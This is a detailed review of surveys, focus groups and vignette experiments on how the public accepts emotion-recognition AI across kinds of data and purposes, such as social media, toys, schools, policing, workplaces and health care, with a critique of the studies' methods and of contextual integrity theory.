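Recommender systems, which suggest what to buy or play next, traditionally use online-behaviour data such as past purchases and listening history. Amazon and Spotify have both patented ways to add biometric data. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Spotify's patent covers a method for processing users' speech and background noise to identify traits such as their emotional state and suggest suitable music. Amazon patented a way to recognise emotion in the voice and described the patent as exploratory, according to Biometric Update's *Emotion and accent voice recognition capabilities patented by Amazon concern privacy experts*. A patent doesn't show that a company will build the product, but researchers can use it as a concrete example when asking the public for their views.

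*Human-First, Please* (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2023) reports a study of 46 British adults. They are apparently the same people who took part in the discussion groups for *On manipulation by emotional AI*, which describes the procedure. In 2021 the team held ten online groups: three with people aged 18 to 34, three with people over 65, two with disabled people and two with people from ethnic minorities. A moderator led each group through a fictional story whose settings included a smart home assistant and a music service. In most settings, participants first made a simple choice, such as whether to accept a system's recommendation, and talked about it. They then saw one fairly good and one less good outcome of the same technology (a method called ContraVision) and discussed the technology's benefits and harms.

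Bakir and her co-authors grouped reactions to the patented technologies under four themes: usefulness, resignation, uneasy terms of engagement, and "human-first". Usefulness covers the benefits that people could see for themselves. When the same groups discussed social media, one participant liked that Facebook showed her relevant adverts, and another found such content relevant and not really intrusive. But people in every type of group disliked having algorithms profile their emotions, even when it made the content more useful.

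"Uneasy terms of engagement" refers to discomfort with the conditions on which people deal with these companies. A listener might enjoy a playlist that suits her mood and still dislike having to let a microphone analyse her voice to get it. "Human-first" is a demand that the technology put people's interests first. The study concluded that well-established criticisms of the kind policymakers can readily act on do apply to these systems, but that alienation and the need for a human-first approach matter most. Alienation here means the feeling that something of one's own has become a company's raw material. A participant named Theo expressed something close to it when the groups discussed social media: "It's a human emotion. We own it." Better security or a clearer consent form would do little for someone who thinks this way, just as a better purpose would do little for the American interviewees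 who objected to any inference at all.

### Resignation

People who are resigned put up with something because they expect to have no say in it. Resignation is easy to mistake for acceptance, because a resigned person may well say in a survey that a use is OK and will be counted in the user statistics. Several of the American interviewees sounded resigned. The woman with depression said she disliked the idea of being manipulated, but a "very realistic part" of her believed that it happened every day. The Australians who told their privacy regulator that consent rarely or never feels like a real choice may be resigned too.

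Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, sees a similar drift in attitudes to biometric systems. *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports his view that people are gradually moving closer to consenting to emotion-observation technology at work and elsewhere, which he connects with their experience of remote work in the pandemic. This is one expert's judgement, but if he is right, a future survey could find more "acceptance" even if nobody had come to like the technology.

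Researchers could separate acceptance from resignation by asking people whether they would switch the system off if doing so had no downside for them. Resigned people would say yes. The British and Australian questions on emotion recognition didn't offer this choice, so some of the 39% of Britons who said OK in 2015 may have been resigned, though it is impossible to tell how many.

Resignation isn't inevitable either. *Artists back campaign against Spotify's emotion tracking patent* (Cooke, 2021) reported that a large number of musicians signed a letter in May 2021 calling Spotify's voice technology "dangerous" and a violation of privacy and other human rights. They wanted neither Spotify nor any other company to use it. The campaign had a named company and a specific plan to oppose, and musicians are better organised than listeners. A person who only suspects that a network is scoring her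 posts has no such target. One of the American interviewees said that if a network told them openly that it was doing this, they could at least choose to delete their posts or leave, but otherwise they had no choice.

### Feelings inferred in conversation with a chatbot

Chatbots can collect both kinds of data, since a typed conversation is online-behaviour data and a spoken one adds the voice. Unlike someone writing a post, a chatbot user addresses the software directly and sees its response. If the software mistakes a joke for despair, the user can correct it immediately.

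There is little evidence about public attitudes here, and it is recent. The most relevant study, *When Should AI Read the Room?* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 about "socially intelligent" agents, both chatbots and robots. Some 89% had already met an agent that seemed socially intelligent to them, nearly always a chatbot. When they described in their own words what makes an agent seem so, 29.5% of all respondents mentioned recognising emotions. On a five-point scale, they rated current agents at 3.66 for recognising and responding appropriately to emotion.

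In the 2019 interviews, by contrast, a participant found it disturbing that a social network might try to understand them like a person. Seven years later, Mathur's respondents counted something very similar as a chatbot's social skill. Part of the explanation may be that chatbot users start the conversation and get an answer they can use. Mathur's respondents were also probably at ease with the technology, since half used a chatbot every day and they were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Rating a chatbot as good at noticing feelings also doesn't mean accepting that it records them.

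The survey's scenarios are more informative on this point. Respondents judged four situations, each with a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remotely operated robot. At home, the agent either noticed that the respondent was overwhelmed with work and suggested a break, or raised the alarm when an elderly parent fell. In hospital, it either gave directions to someone who looked confused, or monitored the respondent's emotional state and alerted the care team to severe distress. For each situation, respondents rated whether they would seek out the service, avoid it, and be glad it existed for others. The researchers combined the three answers into a score from 0 to 1.

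Every combination of situation and agent scored above the midpoint of 0.5. The fall alarm, which detected a physical accident, scored highest, at 0.74 on average. The suggestion to take a break, which involved inferring how someone was coping, scored lowest, at 0.58. Average scores varied more between situations (by 0.15) than between chatbots and robots (by 0.05). The inference about feelings may not be what lowered the score, because the situations also differed in other ways. For example, a fall is more urgent than a heavy workload.

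These scores overstate personal acceptance. Respondents were much more willing to have the services available to other people than to use them themselves. The difference averaged 0.20 on the same scale, and the gap was clear in all 12 combinations. A poll that asks only whether such a chatbot should be available would overstate how many people want it to attend to their own moods.

Mathur and her colleagues told survey respondents to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, but many still hesitated to use it themselves. The survey had no comparison group without this instruction, so it can't show how much the assumption of competence increased acceptance. Respondents who thought more highly of current AI's social intelligence found the scenarios more acceptable (a correlation of .48). This could be because perceived competence makes people more accepting, or because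 enthusiasts rate everything about AI highly.

Of the respondents, 36.5% wrote that they had no concerns. The most common worries were that such agents would weaken human connection and that they would endanger private data, each mentioned by 16.5% of the sample. None of the scenarios involved a company that works out a user's mood from months of chats and uses it for its own ends, which would be closer to what the social media interviewees feared. Favourable answers about a helpful agent therefore don't show that respondents would accept such use.

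### Comparing the kinds of data directly

McStay's 2015 survey comes closest to a national comparison. Britons gave much the same answers about software that studied their social media pictures as about cameras, sensors and voice analysis. But the survey paired each kind of data with a different use, so approval of a use could have offset dislike of the data. It also offered only three answers besides "don't know", too few to show mild preferences.

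By contrast, Mathur and her colleagues cite two American studies from 2025 which found that people's views of emotionally intelligent AI do vary with the data it uses, among other things. The two sets of results may be compatible. People could have a firm general opinion for or against emotion recognition, which a coarse question can detect, and weaker preferences between a camera and a microphone, which only finer measurement can detect. Opinions may also have changed over the ten years between the studies, when cameras, voice assistants and chatbots became much more common.

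To settle this, researchers would have to keep the purpose and recipient fixed and change only the data. Roemmich and Andalibi came close in a factorial vignette study of workplaces and health care that varied the input between facial recognition and the analysis of text or voice, and told respondents to assume consent and confidentiality. But because they treated text and voice as one category, their study can't separate what people write from how they sound, which is the comparison that matters most for chatbots that people can either type or talk to.

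How long a system collects data seems to matter at least as much as which data it collects. Mathur and her colleagues asked people what data they would let a home robot use and store, varying whether the robot ran itself or had a human operator and whether it kept the data at home or in the cloud. Between 42% and 76.5% of respondents would allow speech or video recording while they were interacting with the robot, but only 4.5% to 23% would allow continuous recording of either.

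This is a problem for systems that infer mood, because they need many observations over time. Systems that analyse text face a related problem. Earlier research reviewed by Andalibi and Buss found that users were more comfortable with researchers monitoring depression across many Twitter accounts together than with assessments of individuals. A health authority tracking the mood of a city would probably meet less resistance than a social network scoring the mood of each resident.

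Whether the person meant to reveal anything also seems to matter. The scenarios in the 2019 interviews ranged from posts that stated a feeling to posts that hinted at one or left it out. Grill and Andalibi didn't compare the answers by scenario, so their study can't show how large the effect was. But one participant said that a prediction would feel creepy if they had posted nothing about their feelings, and that an accurate one would be "even creepier", because they couldn't tell how the site had arrived at it. Much online-behaviour data, including clicks and listening history, isn't meant to reveal feelings, and in that respect it is more like a face on a station platform than a post to friends.

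## Acceptance by purpose, from advertising to schools and policing

The same camera and software can help an advertiser choose a poster, a teacher notice bored pupils or a police officer decide whom to question. The theory of contextual integrity has no separate parameter for purpose, but treats it as part of the setting. A hospital exists to treat people, so patients expect it to use their information for treatment. If the theory is right, people should accept an inference most readily when it serves the aim that brought them to the setting, and least readily when it serves someone else's.

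### Eleven settings in the United States

*Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States* (2025) offers the broadest comparison of purposes. Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber surveyed nearly 600 Americans about their comfort with emotion AI in eleven settings: health care, education, work, job interviews, border control, public spaces, cars, social media, consumer research, children's toys and personal pursuits.

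Comfort with emotion AI was low in every setting. It was highest in health care, but the researchers call the low comfort there striking because emotion AI in health care is often praised. Respondents were especially uneasy about its use in social media, job interviews and consumer research. The University of Michigan School of Information's announcement gives this order but no average ratings, so the size of health care's lead is unclear.

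The severity of the possible harm doesn't explain the low comfort with all three. An applicant can lose a job because of how an employer scores an interview, but consumer research seems mild. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes how the emotion AI company Zenus told Hilton Hotels that an event with puppies and ice cream had been more engaging than the open bar. A guest whose face the software misread probably lost nothing. But the guests gained nothing from the analysis either, while Hilton learned something about planning events. Some respondents may also have pictured more intrusive research than this.

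Respondents were also somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness and surprise than with software that detects other emotions. This is probably because happiness and surprise seldom count against anyone, whereas sadness can suggest illness, and anger or fear can suggest a threat. Face-reading software also recognises happiness comparatively well. In the Korean study of video viewers, the software's scores agreed with people's own reports much better for joy than for sadness.

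Some of the most worthwhile uses depend on inferring emotions that people are less comfortable letting software detect, and that the software probably misreads more often. A service that looks for people at risk of suicide has to infer despair, while a company testing an advert mainly wants to know whether viewers enjoyed it. Health care still came first among the eleven settings, so a good enough purpose may outweigh discomfort with the emotion inferred.

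### Ten uses in Britain

In summer 2022, for *Emotional AI Survey, UK*, McStay, Bakir and two colleagues asked 2,068 British adults 38 questions about ten uses of emotional AI: care homes for elderly people, policing, private security, schools, employment, cars, home robots, political campaigning, children's toys, and "digital manipulation tools" on social media. Respondents read a short description of each use, then agreed or disagreed with three to five statements about it, some favourable and some critical. The statements covered nine themes, but the team did not test every theme for every use, to avoid tiring people, so the survey does not give comparable overall scores for the ten uses.

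A majority of respondents were uncomfortable with most of the ten uses. They were least comfortable with manipulation tools, namely deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio that AI generates) and bots (programs that pose as human users). Only 19% were comfortable with these and 59% were uncomfortable. Respondents were more comfortable with toys that respond to a child's feelings, at 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable and 28% who did not know. *On manipulation by emotional AI* analyses the results for manipulation tools and toys, and the UK Data Archive holds the results for the other eight uses.

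Toys were among the less unpopular uses in the survey, although they had been one of the two main sources of concern in the earlier discussion groups. The concerns participants raised there help explain the difference.

### Why social media and toys worried people

Drawing on several earlier accounts, Bakir's team define manipulation as undermining a person's autonomy, meaning the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. According to Susser and colleagues, a manipulator uses hidden means to exploit someone's cognitive or emotional weaknesses and steer their decisions. An app that detected loneliness and picked that moment to sell a paid companion would qualify. Cass Sunstein, who favours policies that nudge people towards better choices, considers an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect.

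An earlier paper by Bakir and others sets a stricter standard, under which persuasion is manipulative unless it is informed and freely chosen, without threats or incentives such as subsidies. By that standard, the yoga discount that one American interviewee said she would welcome after a breakup might be manipulative. Most people would probably find the standard too strict, but it draws attention to the worry that the seller knows why a welcome offer will work and the customer may not.

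Besides the smart home assistant and the music service, the story put to the ten focus groups covered social media, a toy, a surveillance sensor at a bus station, a tool that evaluates sales calls, and a hire car. Although the researchers had not planned to ask about manipulation, participants repeatedly raised it, but only about social media and the toy.

In the social media setting, the main character sees a video that a friend has shared, with an animation of dancing bears and the broadcaster David Attenborough. Participants chose a thumbs up or a thumbs down before discussing that Attenborough was a deepfake. Theo, who later objected that people own their emotions, expected to laugh at the bears and to trust the post because a friend had shared it. In the better outcome, Facebook sends the user to a page that corrects false claims about climate change. In the worse one, the user's feed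 fills with conspiracy theories, including one that Covid vaccines connect people to the 5G network.

Participants replied with stories from their own lives. Joanne knew someone who kept passing on conspiracy posts despite knowing that some were fake, and who had become "a bag of nerves". Alice's aunt, a nurse, had refused the vaccine after reading about it on Facebook. Carol had read something on Facebook "mindlessly" and later caught herself repeating it. From these accounts, the team concluded that existing definitions of manipulation covered exploiting a person's weakness but left out another way a system could manipulate people, by damaging their capacity for rational thought and action.

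The story probably prompted some of this concern. It contained a deepfake and a conspiracy theory, and the groups met in 2021, when many people were deciding whether to have a Covid vaccine. In one group the moderator raised the possibility that Facebook could profile people's feelings as well as their likes, and asked, "does that make it worse?" Participants might have talked less about manipulation if the story had featured a network that recommended cheerful music. What happened to Alice's aunt is a good reason to worry about Facebook, but it isn't clearly a reason to worry about emotion recognition, because a platform can also spread false stories by counting clicks, without inferring anyone's emotions.

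The toy involved emotion recognition more directly. In the story, the main character thinks about buying a toy dinosaur for a friend's child. The dinosaur detects the child's speech and facial expressions and responds with "99 roars, grunts, coos and head postures". According to the packaging, it also builds a profile of the child, which lets parents monitor the child's wellbeing and get parenting advice and recommendations for the maker's other products.

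Some participants liked the idea. Samuel thought the toy would be "a decent substitute" when parents were busy. But Ron suspected its real purpose was to detect when a child struggled with reading so that the company could sell the parents a remedy. Linda thought parents would feel inadequate if a toy kept reporting what their child lacked. Bina feared it might steer a child towards the AI's values and away from the family's. Ruby, who had raised children for nine years, wanted no parenting advice from a toy. Better accuracy would not resolve any of these objections, and it would worsen Ron's, since a toy that reliably spotted reading difficulties would be a better sales tool.

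In both settings, a company offers something pleasant and can profit from what it learns about the user's feelings. Both also involve people whom the participants thought easy to influence, such as children, tired parents and anxious relatives. Participants told more stories about other people falling for false content than about falling for it themselves. Niamh and Carol, who admitted to falling for it, said they had noticed and corrected themselves. The third-person effect, the tendency to see others as more easily influenced than oneself, may have led participants to overestimate how helpless other people are.

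Researchers have not established whether platforms manipulate people by profiling their emotions. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's news feed gave extra weight to emotional reactions. In studies published later, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, changed users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The changes greatly affected what people did online but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes or belief in false claims. A longer study, or one outside an election campaign, might find larger effects. Bakir's team found even less research on manipulation by systems that use biometric data. Worry about manipulation still affects acceptance, because people decide whether to allow a system by what they think it could do to them.

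### What the manipulation questions measured

The survey question on social media needs careful reading. Respondents read that AI can produce lifelike duplicates of real people, which others can use to deliver "emotionally powerful but false messages", and that bots can amplify messages for or against a cause. Nearly three quarters agreed that such tools would make it harder to know which messages or people are real, and a similar share said the same about knowing which are genuinely popular.

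The software in that description makes the message more emotional, but it doesn't have to recognise the recipient's emotions. The 59% who were uncomfortable were objecting to deception in politics, and the word "false" must have encouraged them. The team also had a more benign example in mind, a Pakistani climate campaign called the Apologia Project, which showed today's world leaders apologising from the year 2032 for their failure to act. Respondents might have been more tolerant of that, but the description they read didn't mention it. The least popular of the ten uses is therefore poor evidence about emotion recognition, although it shows how strongly people dislike emotional persuasion based on a lie.

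The toy question did describe emotion recognition, in a toy that would interpret the emotion in a child's tone of voice and adapt its play or try to cheer the child up. The favourable statement was "I would be comfortable with this as it sounds like fun", followed by a wish to have had such toys in childhood. Anyone who thought the toy harmless but dull could reasonably have disagreed, so the 34% figure for discomfort may be too high.

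Concern was much more common than discomfort. Some 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go and who could use it, for example advertisers trying to sell the child more toys, and 63% were concerned about what the toy might say or advise. Only 34% said they were uncomfortable with the toy, so at least half of those concerned about the data were either comfortable with the toy or undecided. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because survey respondents tend to agree with statements, and agreement meant comfort in one case and concern in the other.

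Even so, the gap fits what the groups said. Paul, one of the younger participants, thought it "just depends on what the data is used for" and saw a problem if the company used the data to promote other toys. The same toy may cheer up a sad child and report the sadness to an advertiser. Many people would accept the first purpose and refuse the second, but they can give only one answer to a general question about emotion-sensing toys.

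### Schools, police and cars

Using the technology in schools raises similar worries about children, but schools aren't trying to sell them anything. Education Data Futures' *Automated empathy in education* explains that advocates hope to support perseverance and cooperation as well as academic learning, and to give every child close attention even as classes grow. Intel has researched a classroom system that predicts engagement, partly from cameras that extract facial landmarks. No British school was using such a system when the article appeared in 2022, so survey respondents were judging something they had not seen in their children's classrooms.

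Britons in McStay's 2020 survey rejected emotion recognition in schools about as often as in cars or adverts. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 67% opposed facial recognition in schools and 70% supported companies voluntarily pausing sales to schools. Facial recognition identifies people rather than inferring their feelings, so these figures reflect attitudes to cameras that analyse pupils, not to emotion recognition.

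The European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Andalibi, quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, calls the ban imperfect but a step in the right direction. The exceptions broadly match the purposes people say they find easier to accept.

Policing gives a clearer comparison because one organisation can use similar data for different purposes. Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if its regulated* reports a 2024 survey in which about 60% supported using biometric technology, such as live facial recognition, to catch suspects in crowded places. Only 29% were comfortable with using biometric data to decide whether someone is telling the truth. The first figure measures support and the second comfort, which may explain part of the 31-point gap, but hardly all of it.

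Truthfulness is not an emotion, but software that claims to detect lies usually relies on signs of stress or fear, so opinion on it is the closest available guide to opinion on emotion recognition by police. It makes sense that people accept lie-detection software less than facial recognition. An officer can check the identity of a man whom facial recognition has wrongly picked out, but a nervous man whom software judges to be lying has no document that proves he was only nervous. Catching a wanted suspect also has an obvious public benefit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that people accepted facial recognition when they saw a public benefit and safeguards were in place. Nearly half (49%) supported its use in day-to-day policing on those terms, while 61% opposed its use on public transport.

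In 2020, people accepted emotion recognition in cars no more than in schools or adverts, even though a system that notices an angry or exhausted driver could save that driver's life. Americans also reported low comfort with emotion AI in cars. One explanation is that carmakers want to use the same sensors to improve the "cabin experience" as well as safety, and respondents may have imagined the car choosing music or selling their data as readily as preventing a crash. Privacy researchers call the gradual use of data for new purposes function creep. If people expect function creep, a good purpose reassures them only as long as they believe the organisation will stick to it.

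### Which explanation fits the ranking

The British figures below come from surveys with different questions. The 2020 survey recorded outright rejection and the later ones recorded comfort, so gaps of a few points mean little. A dash marks a figure that the published account does not give.

| Use | Year | Comfortable | Uncomfortable or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion data for political advertising | 2020 | – | 66% |
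| Deepfakes and bots for political and social causes | 2022 | 19% | 59% |
| Emotion recognition in schools | 2020 | – | about 58% |
| Emotion recognition in cars | 2020 | – | about 58% |
| Adverts that respond to the viewer's body | 2020 | – | about 58% |
| Biometric data to judge whether someone is telling the truth | 2024 | 29% | – |
| Toys that respond to emotion in a child's voice | 2022 | 38% | 34% |

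Political persuasion was the least welcome use of emotion data in 2020, and deepfakes and bots for political and social causes ranked last in 2022. Children's toys were the least unpopular use in the table. Americans ranked health care highest, but it still was not popular.

The ability to refuse explains little of this. Travellers can't refuse at a border, but border control was not among the settings that made Americans most uneasy. Social media was, although nobody has to have an account. Americans were also more comfortable with emotion AI in health care, where patients may hardly be able to object, than for their own pursuits, where refusing is presumably easiest. Refusal could still matter within a single purpose. Toys met much less opposition than schools, and parents can choose not to buy a toy but can't easily withdraw a child from a school's cameras. But the questions differed too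 much to show that refusal was the reason.

Vulnerability does not explain acceptance in general either, because patients are vulnerable and health care was the most accepted purpose. It does seem to make people more worried about a purpose they already distrust. Focus group participants were afraid for children and anxious relatives because they thought a company would exploit them. When a doctor learns that a patient is frightened, people expect the doctor to use that knowledge to help.

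Commercial gain is a better explanation. It fits people's low comfort with consumer research and social media, and their concern about where the toy's data would go. But people also object to uses in political campaigns and police interviews, where no company need profit. Health care in the United States is often a business, yet it was still the most accepted use. People seem to object less to someone making money than to someone making money from knowing things about them that they would rather keep private.

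Benefit to the person best fits the pattern of acceptance, provided the benefit is substantial and the organisation has no strong interest working against it. A patient and a hospital both want the patient to get better, whereas an employer interviewing an applicant is looking for reasons to turn people down. A voter gains nothing when a campaign learns what frightens them. Small benefits don't seem to count for much. In McStay's 2015 survey, Britons were about as likely to reject games and films that adapted to their feelings as outdoor adverts that did so, even though the games and films were meant to entertain them. In the 2026 survey of chatbots and robots, an alarm for a parent who has fallen scored well above a suggestion to take a break.

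The toy is the strongest evidence for this, because the same respondents judged two uses of one product. They were split when they considered whether the toy would be fun for the child, but about two thirds were concerned when they considered who else might use the data. The difference in wording weakens the comparison, but neither the child's vulnerability nor the parents' freedom not to buy can explain the change, because both were the same in each case.

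Cars remain a problem for this explanation. Americans may also have put health care first because they trust doctors, or because they like hospitals better than job interviews. The Michigan survey can't separate these possibilities, since its eleven settings differ in organisation, stakes and kind of data all at once. The explanation was also proposed after the results were known, and it is easy to find a pattern that fits only a dozen or so uses. A stricter test would describe one system, such as a camera that detects drowsy drivers, and tell some respondents that only the driver sees the result and others that the insurer sees it too. If acceptance depends on benefit to the person, the second group should be much less willing to accept the camera, even if both groups are equally free to switch it off.

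## The same inference in health care and at work

In an experiment reported in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked Americans to imagine their employer and their health-care provider using the same software, with the same data and for the same purposes. On a scale from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable), respondents gave the employer about 32 on average and the provider about 50. The purpose also affected their ratings, but by less.

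### Fifty-six scenarios

The experiment was a factorial vignette survey. Each scenario combined one of two settings (work or health care), one of two kinds of data (images or video of the face, or records of speech and writing) and one of 14 purposes. That makes 56 combinations, and everyone rated all of them with a slider, in random order. One scenario, slightly reworded, went like this:

> You are an employee, and your employer has a program that automatically detects your emotional states. It uses records of what you say or type and how you say it, such as how fast, gathered from your devices and daily activities. Its purpose is to find out whether any employees might harm others. How comfortable are you with this, from 0 to 100?

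In the matching health-care scenario, a patient replaces the employee and a provider replaces the employer. Only one purpose had to differ. The employer assesses work performance, while the provider assesses overall health.

Respondents first read that "emotional state" covered both emotions and moods, including fear, happiness, boredom and depression. They were also told to assume, unless a scenario specified otherwise, that the employer or provider had their consent, for example on a form, would share the information with nobody else, and would keep it for as long as the law allowed.

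The promises of consent and confidentiality probably raised the ratings. Real employers may not ask for consent, and Roemmich and Andalibi doubt that it means much when the person asking controls your pay. None of the scenarios mentioned errors, and many of the purposes implied a benefit, which the researchers admit may have made the answers more favourable. Indefinite data storage may have lowered the ratings. On balance, people were judging a more considerate version of the technology than they were likely to meet.

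Roemmich and Andalibi recruited two samples through Prolific. The first, in October 2021, had 300 people and matched the US population on sex, age and race. The second, which they call the minoritised sample, was recruited between December 2021 and February 2022. It had 385 people who were people of colour, were transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness. All the answers predate ChatGPT, which matters most for the purposes that involve a chatbot.

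In *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, a doctoral dissertation that includes a revised version of the study, Roemmich (2025) explains that the study measured comfort rather than acceptability because people may call a practice acceptable when they are resigned to it, especially workers and patients with few choices. A comfort rating is less open to that problem, though it can't show what people would put up with.

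### The model behind the results

One person's ratings are not independent of each other, because someone wary of the technology will tend to give low ratings throughout. Roemmich and Andalibi therefore used a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of a scenario from the habits of the person rating it. They fitted it four times, once for each combination of sample and setting, so each model covers 28 ratings per person. In symbols:

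yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Sⱼ + γₚ + δDᵢ + θ₁Tᵢ + θ₂Eᵢ + θ₃Cᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

- yᵢⱼ is person i's comfort with scenario j.
- β₀, the intercept, is the predicted rating when all the other terms are zero.
- Sⱼ is 1 if the software analyses speech or text and 0 if it analyses the face, so β₁ is the difference between them.
- γₚ is the effect of purpose p, compared with a baseline purpose: giving the employer or provider "data-driven insights" into people's wellbeing.
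- Dᵢ stands for the person's race or ethnicity, gender, mental health history and education, and δ for the effects of these.
- Tᵢ is how far the person trusts the employer or provider with sensitive information, Eᵢ is how sensitive they consider emotional information in that organisation's hands, and Cᵢ is their general concern about privacy. All three run from 0 to 100.
- uᵢ is the person's remaining tendency to rate everything high or low.
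- εᵢⱼ is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

The paper's text describes a model with random slopes, in which the effect of a camera, for example, could also vary from person to person. However, the results tables list only uᵢ, and the formula above follows the tables. If the slopes are missing, the reported uncertainty is too small, especially for the comparison between face and speech, because each person's 14 pairs of ratings are treated as nearly independent evidence when they reflect one attitude to cameras.

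Ratings varied more between people than between scenarios. Within a setting, differences between respondents accounted for about 70% of the variation before Roemmich and Andalibi added any explanatory factors.

The intercept appears to be the prediction for a white man with a degree and no mental illness who scores 0 on trust, sensitivity and privacy concern, which describes hardly anyone. In the representative sample it is 36.64 for work and 28.91 for health care. The researchers add each purpose's coefficient to the intercept and call the result predicted comfort, which is between about 19 and 31 for patients and between about 31 and 43 for workers. These predictions make patients look less comfortable than workers, but the actual ratings are higher for health care. Trust raises comfort a great deal, and a prediction that starts from zero trust removes any advantage that doctors have over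 employers, so the plain averages are the better guide.

### How much the setting and the purpose mattered

Those averages were 32.50 for work and 49.70 for health care in the representative sample, and almost identical in the minoritised one (32.55 and 50.02). Roemmich and Andalibi call the judgements "generally unfavorable", which is right for work. The health-care average of about 50 seems to reflect disagreement more than indifference. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was over 32 for health care, whereas ratings spread evenly over the whole scale would have given about 29.

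Because everyone rated every purpose, the average rating for each purpose can be calculated from the coefficients and the overall averages. The table gives the coefficients and these averages for the representative sample. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.05).

| Purpose of the inference | Work: coefficient | Work: average | Health care: coefficient | Health care: average |
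|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights into wellbeing (baseline) | 0 | 31 | 0 | 52 |
| Find people who may harm others | +6.39* | 38 | −0.26 | 52 |
| Share with academic researchers | +4.18* | 35 | −2.61* | 50 |
| Find people who may harm themselves | +3.20* | 34 | −0.27 | 52 |
| Infer mental health of the group only | +2.63* | 34 | −4.32* | 48 |
| Develop a therapy program, such as a chatbot | +1.68 | 33 | −7.91* | 44 |
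| Diagnose neurological disorders earlier | +0.55 | 32 | +2.19* | 54 |
| Assess work performance or overall health | −0.88 | 30 | −1.91 | 50 |
| Diagnose mental illness earlier | −1.32 | 30 | −1.98* | 50 |
| Infer each individual's mental health | −3.48* | 28 | −5.52* | 47 |

At work, respondents rated searching for people who might harm others highest and inferring each individual's mental health lowest. In health care, earlier diagnosis of neurological disorders, such as dementia or ADHD, was the only purpose rated clearly above the baseline, and the therapy program was rated lowest. The minoritised sample had the same highest- and lowest-rated purposes in each setting, with coefficients of +7.03 and −3.70 at work and +3.47 and −7.88 in health care.

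The least popular purpose in health care scored 44, higher than the most popular one at work, which scored 38. Changing the purpose moved the average by about ten points within each setting, while changing from employer to health-care provider moved it by 17. The minus signs in the health-care column mean that patients liked those purposes less than the baseline, which they had rated fairly well, not that they liked them less than workers did.

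These results only partly support the idea that people accept an inference when it benefits them. Therapy came last in health care, although it is meant to benefit the patient. At work, the use that came first was a system that looks for dangerous colleagues, which does not benefit the person it flags. Respondents probably pictured themselves as the colleague the system protects rather than the one it flags.

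The therapy result is also the one most likely to be out of date. In 2021 most people found the idea of a chatbot therapist strange. Chatbots were familiar by the time of Mathur and her colleagues' 2026 survey, so a repeat of the experiment could well show a smaller penalty.

Trust was more strongly associated with comfort than any purpose was. In the representative sample, each extra point of trust in the employer went with 0.54 more points of comfort, and each extra point of trust in the provider with 0.44. For two otherwise similar employees who rate their trust at 70 and 30, the model predicts a gap in comfort of almost 22 points in every scenario. In the minoritised sample, the coefficients were 0.40 for employers and 0.53 for providers. These associations don't prove that trust increases comfort. Respondents answered the trust questions after the scenarios, and imagining an employer's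 emotion software might have lowered their trust in employers.

Perceived sensitivity had the opposite effect. Each extra point lowered comfort at work by 0.30 in the representative sample and 0.25 in the minoritised one, but lowered comfort in health care by only about 0.1 in both. Respondents considered emotional information more sensitive when a health care provider had it than when an employer did, but were still more comfortable with the provider having it. People already tell doctors things they would not tell a manager. General concern about privacy, which many privacy surveys measure, did not predict comfort in any of the four models.

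### A contradiction about faces

Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents judged inferences from speech and text more favourably than inferences from the face. In the representative sample, speech and text scored 2.69 points higher at work and 4.13 higher in health care. In the minoritised sample, the differences were 4.25 and 5.35, though the paper's running text gives the last figure as 4.34, which does not change the direction. In the 2025 dissertation, Roemmich puts the advantage at two to five points. The paper's introduction states that respondents consistently judged inferences from speech and text "more negatively", but this must be a slip, because in the next sentence Roemmich and Andalibi interpret the finding as a judgement against facial emotion recognition.

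A gap of three to five points on a 100-point scale is small. It fits the suggestion that people have a mild preference about data, which McStay's 2015 survey was too coarse to detect. This preference is much weaker than their preference for a provider over an employer.

A published version might correct such slips, but there does not seem to be one yet. The manuscript was under revision for the journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, and Roemmich's CV, which has entries for 2026, still lists it as under review. The dissertation has the same main figures.

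### Purpose as a sixth parameter

In the theory of contextual integrity, purpose matters only through the aims of the setting. Roemmich and Andalibi argue that this isn't enough. When they changed only the purpose within each setting and held the theory's five parameters constant, people's comfort changed.

The theory could account for this, since some purposes serve a setting's aims better than others, but Roemmich and Andalibi give cases where the aims lead to the wrong prediction. Diagnosing dementia and diagnosing depression both serve the aims of health care, yet one raised patients' comfort and the other lowered it. Assessing performance is an ordinary part of an employer's business, yet it lowered workers' comfort, although only the minoritised sample's drop of 2.55 points was clearly more than chance. Passing information to academic researchers has nothing to do with most workplaces,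 yet it raised comfort by 4.18 points in the representative sample. Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that purpose has an effect of its own and should become the theory's sixth parameter. They add that Nissenbaum has acknowledged that the importance of purpose was less clear when she developed the theory.

The experiment gives good evidence that purpose matters, but weaker evidence that the theory needs purpose as a separate parameter, because several of the purposes also changed one of the original five parameters. Sharing data with researchers adds a recipient. An inference about a group has a different subject from an inference about one employee. Dementia and depression are different types of information, and a person might fear the stigma of one more than the other. The starting point was always an emotional state, but what the employer or provider would finally learn varied.

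Theorists also have the simpler option of treating purpose as part of the transmission principle, so that the provider may use this information only for diagnosis. Roemmich notes in the dissertation that researchers who apply the theory often do this. The dissertation is also less critical of the theory than the paper is. It concludes that, with some exceptions, people generally judged a flow more appropriate when it served the aims of its setting, as the theory predicts.

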